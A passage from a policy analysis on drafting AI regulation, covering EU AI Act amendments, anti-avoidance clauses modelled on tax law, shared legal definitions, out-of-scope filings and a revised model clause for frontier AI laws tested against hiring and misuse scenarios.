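The EU has now adopted a duty of this kind. The amendments to the AI Act were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help needed for compliance. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

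When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original developer must also help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. Yew and colleagues predicted that developers would describe their intended uses narrowly so that customers take over their duties, and this exception gives developers another reason to do so.

An organisation might also outsource work to evade a rule about named organisations. The AI Act's high-risk list addresses this for public authorities by covering systems that others use "on behalf of" them. But the European Commission says that an accounting firm checking for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations acts for itself, so its software isn't high-risk as a law enforcement system. Drafters who borrow the phrase "on behalf of" should expect disputes about whom a firm is acting for.

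### Anti-avoidance clauses

Legislators can't predict every workaround, and *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that AI will make loopholes quicker to find and exploit. A general clause against avoidance gives courts a rule to apply when a new loophole appears.

California's privacy statute, the basis for the state's rules on automated decisions, already has an anti-avoidance clause. It requires courts and the privacy agency to disregard intermediate steps if they were parts of a single transaction "intended from the beginning" to avoid the law (*California Code, Civil Code*, FindLaw). This might apply to an employer that hired someone only to click "approve", but the agency would have to prove what the employer intended.

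Tests of purpose have caused trouble in tax law. In *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, an Irish company had bought a debt claim against the British arm of the failed bank Lehman Brothers. A tax treaty exempted the interest from British tax unless one of the main purposes of the purchase was to take advantage of the exemption. The tax authority argued that this must have been a main purpose because the purchase would not have been worthwhile without the exemption. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in 2026, and Singh's *HMRC's appeal dismissed* (2026) reports that the company kept the exemption. An employer could answer a purpose test even more easily, because almost anyone who adds a reviewer can say that the purpose was to catch mistakes.

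A clause based on effect would stop firms from avoiding the law by adding intermediaries. It could read "an added reviewer, company or step does not take an outcome outside this law if people would get substantially the same results without it". Yew and colleagues describe a firm that sends AI outputs to staff outside the EU, who then make decisions about people inside it. Under this clause, sending the outputs abroad would not take those decisions outside the law if the staff simply passed on the AI's choices.

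Elsewhere, general clauses have a mixed record. Canada has had one in its income tax law since 1988, and Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* called it "reasonably effective". The authorities used it to assess C$4.1 billion of tax in the fiscal years 2016 to 2021, according to BLG's *Canada releases consultation paper to strengthen the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2022). But *More Is Not Always Better*, a study by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel of the EU's wider set of anti-avoidance measures since 2015, concludes that they closed some avoidance channels but brought in little revenue for the complexity and compliance costs they added.

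A general clause also depends on enforcement. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids them from splitting up services to stay below its thresholds and from using technical or contractual means to undermine its obligations. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings under the act, on various obligations. Two had ended in fines and four were still open, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* reports that investigations take about twice the 12-month target. A rejected job applicant can't wait two years for a regulator to decide that the employer's reviewer didn't count.

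### One definition or several

Laws that share a definition leave fewer gaps between them. The AI Act, for example, takes its meaning of "profiling" from the GDPR, so a company can't describe the same software as profiling under one and not the other. *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Yazgan, 2026) recommends harmonising the definitions of "high-risk" and "automated decision systems" across the EU and the US. Businesses operating in several American states would also save money if they had fewer definitions to check.

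But definitions can differ between laws for good reason. Under the GDPR, data about someone's body or behaviour counts as biometric only if it can uniquely identify them or confirm who they are. The AI Act omits that condition. The European Commission explains that the Act also covers uses such as emotion recognition, which can harm people the system never identifies. Reusing the GDPR's definition in the AI Act would have left those people out.

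Reusing a definition in a new context can cause problems. The Act's drafters defined "serious incident" for AI systems and then applied the same definition to general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that definition could defeat the purpose of reporting, and supports the Commission's decision to include cybersecurity breaches as well.

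The best compromise is probably for laws to share definitions of basic terms, such as "output", "material influence" and "meaningful human review", while each law sets its own threshold of seriousness and its own duties. A cross-reference could read "material influence has the same meaning as in the employment act". But one bad amendment or court ruling could then weaken every law that uses the term.

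Crenshaw asked Colorado to presume that businesses comply with its act if they comply with California's privacy rules or Article 22. This could import the narrower definitions in those rules into Colorado's act. If a careful recruiter puts an employer outside California's rules, the employer complies with them by doing nothing, and could then claim to comply in Colorado too. Letting organisations reuse paperwork is safer. According to A&O Shearman, the amended AI Act lets them copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment that some of them must also carry out.

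### Recording what is out of scope

New York's missing audits were hard to interpret because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it leaves no record of that decision. A law could require that "an organisation that uses software in hiring, credit, housing or care and judges it to be out of scope must record why and file a short summary".

Under the AI Act, a developer that exempts a system on the high-risk list because its task is minor must write down the system's intended purpose, the exemption it relies on and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The developer must also register the system in an EU database before selling it. The Commission proposed dropping the registration in 2025, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, as A&O Shearman reports. Regulators can fine a developer that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

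This would be cheap for most organisations. At the $40 an hour used in the earlier example, two hours of work costs $80 per system. The bigger weakness is that an organisation can file nothing. The EU's register has this weakness because a developer that denies its product was meant for a listed use has no exemption to register. California's first inventory had it too, until officials started asking questions. Regulators would need to visit a random sample of organisations that filed nothing.

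### A model clause for a frontier AI law

These techniques could fit into a clause like the following, which borrows SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds to define large-scale harm.

1. This Act covers an outcome if a frontier model's output or action materially influenced it and it seriously affects a person or causes large-scale harm.
2. A person's review, approval or supervision does not take an outcome outside this Act.
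3. If the output was available before the outcome, the organisation that used the model must show that it made no material difference.
4. Steps and systems that contribute to one outcome count together.
5. The organisation that used the model must give affected people notice, reasons and a human review, and must report large-scale harm to the regulator.
6. An added reviewer, company or step does not take an outcome outside this Act if people would get substantially the same results without it.
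7. An organisation that judges a use in hiring, credit, housing or care to be outside this Act must record why and file a summary.

Suppose a vendor builds the hiring tool on a frontier model. The clause covers the 190 rejections because the ranking influenced them, even though the recruiter approved each one. It also covers the careful recruiter's decisions unless the employer can show that the ranking made no difference, perhaps because the recruiter recorded a view before seeing it. But the clause doesn't settle who is responsible. The vendor ran the model and the employer acted on the list, so either can say that the other "used" it.

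Better wording can't stop the vendor from switching to a small model that the law doesn't cover, and the same people might still lose the same interviews. The amount of computing power used in training has little to do with whether a ranking is fair, so employment law has to cover the tool whatever its size, ideally with the same definition of influence.

Item 4 treats the hiring agent's steps as one outcome, but the agent produced no output about the 11 people whose applications it missed. The clause should state that a model can influence an outcome by leaving someone out. Those 11 people would still get no notice. The employer should therefore also have to announce the tool in the job advertisement, so that applicants at least know software might miss their applications.

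In the third test, a model explains to a criminal how to carry out the $2 billion attack on hospitals. Unlike SB 53, the clause covers this attack, because it applies even when a person carries out the model's advice. However, item 5 requires the criminal to report it. Only the developer could realistically be given that duty, but item 3 would be unfair to the developer, which may have a record of the conversation but can't know what the attacker could have done without it. The developer should instead have to report the attack once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its model contributed. Advice should count only if it helped substantially more than public sources would, because otherwise every search for a textbook fact could become an incident.

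Item 1 would also miss July's break-in at Hugging Face, which did too little damage. The revised clause therefore includes serious risks.

1. This Act covers an outcome if a frontier model materially influenced it, including by leaving out a person or a fact, and it seriously affects a person, causes large-scale harm or creates a serious risk of such harm.
2. A person's review, approval, supervision or action does not take an outcome outside this Act.
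3. An organisation that decides about a person must show that any output it had available, or that determined which cases it considered, made no material difference.
4. Steps and systems that contribute to one outcome count together, whoever runs them, if each could change what the next concludes.
5. The organisation in whose name a decision takes effect must tell people about the model beforehand and give those it affects reasons and a human review. Whoever supplies or runs the model must provide the information this requires.
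6. A developer must report large-scale harm, or a serious risk of it, within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that its model influenced it. Advice counts only if it gave substantially more help than public sources.
7. An added reviewer, company or step does not take an outcome outside this Act if people would get substantially the same results without it.
8. An organisation that judges a use in hiring, credit, housing or care to be outside this Act must record why and file a summary.

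The revision still leaves a gap if the criminal downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, because the developer has no conversation to examine and may never have grounds to report anything. "Serious risk" is also vague, so a regulator would have to publish examples, starting with an agent that breaks into another company.

### Objections

The most common complaint about clauses like this one is that they cover too much. The influence test narrows the clause by excluding outputs that could not have changed the result, and the requirement of a serious effect excludes spam filters and most scheduling. The clause still covers a lot of software, so the duties have to be light for ordinary cases. Colorado did roughly this when it replaced its 2024 act.

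A broad clause can also leave organisations unsure whether it applies to them. Schuett points out that EU law requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, and that American courts can strike down laws that are too vague. Listing the evidence that disproves influence should help organisations tell whether they are covered.

The anti-avoidance item makes the uncertainty worse. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti Avoidance Rule* (2016) advises governments to target "blatant, artificial or contrived arrangements" without impeding ordinary business, and concedes that the difference between the two is a matter of degree. When Canada planned to strengthen its tax rule, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected to an automatic penalty that ignored whether the taxpayer had behaved reasonably. An AI law could avoid that objection by not fining an organisation that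 filed an honest summary and turned out to be wrong, while still requiring it to give people the notices it had missed.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. Those figures reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a notice and a short explanation would cost much less. Reusable assessments and information from suppliers would reduce the cost further, though a small employer would still pay more per applicant than a large one.

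Giving employers lighter duties if their reviewers pass tests would partly address the worry about less careful human review. No law has done this on a large scale, so it is hard to know how much it would help.

The most basic objection is that legislators should not write such clauses at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules made for a particular technology tend to be brittle and to protect established companies, and that the common law's general tools can already deal with new inventions. Mobley's case against Workday gives this some support. But general law seldom requires an employer to tell applicants that software was involved, and someone rejected once would probably never suspect it.
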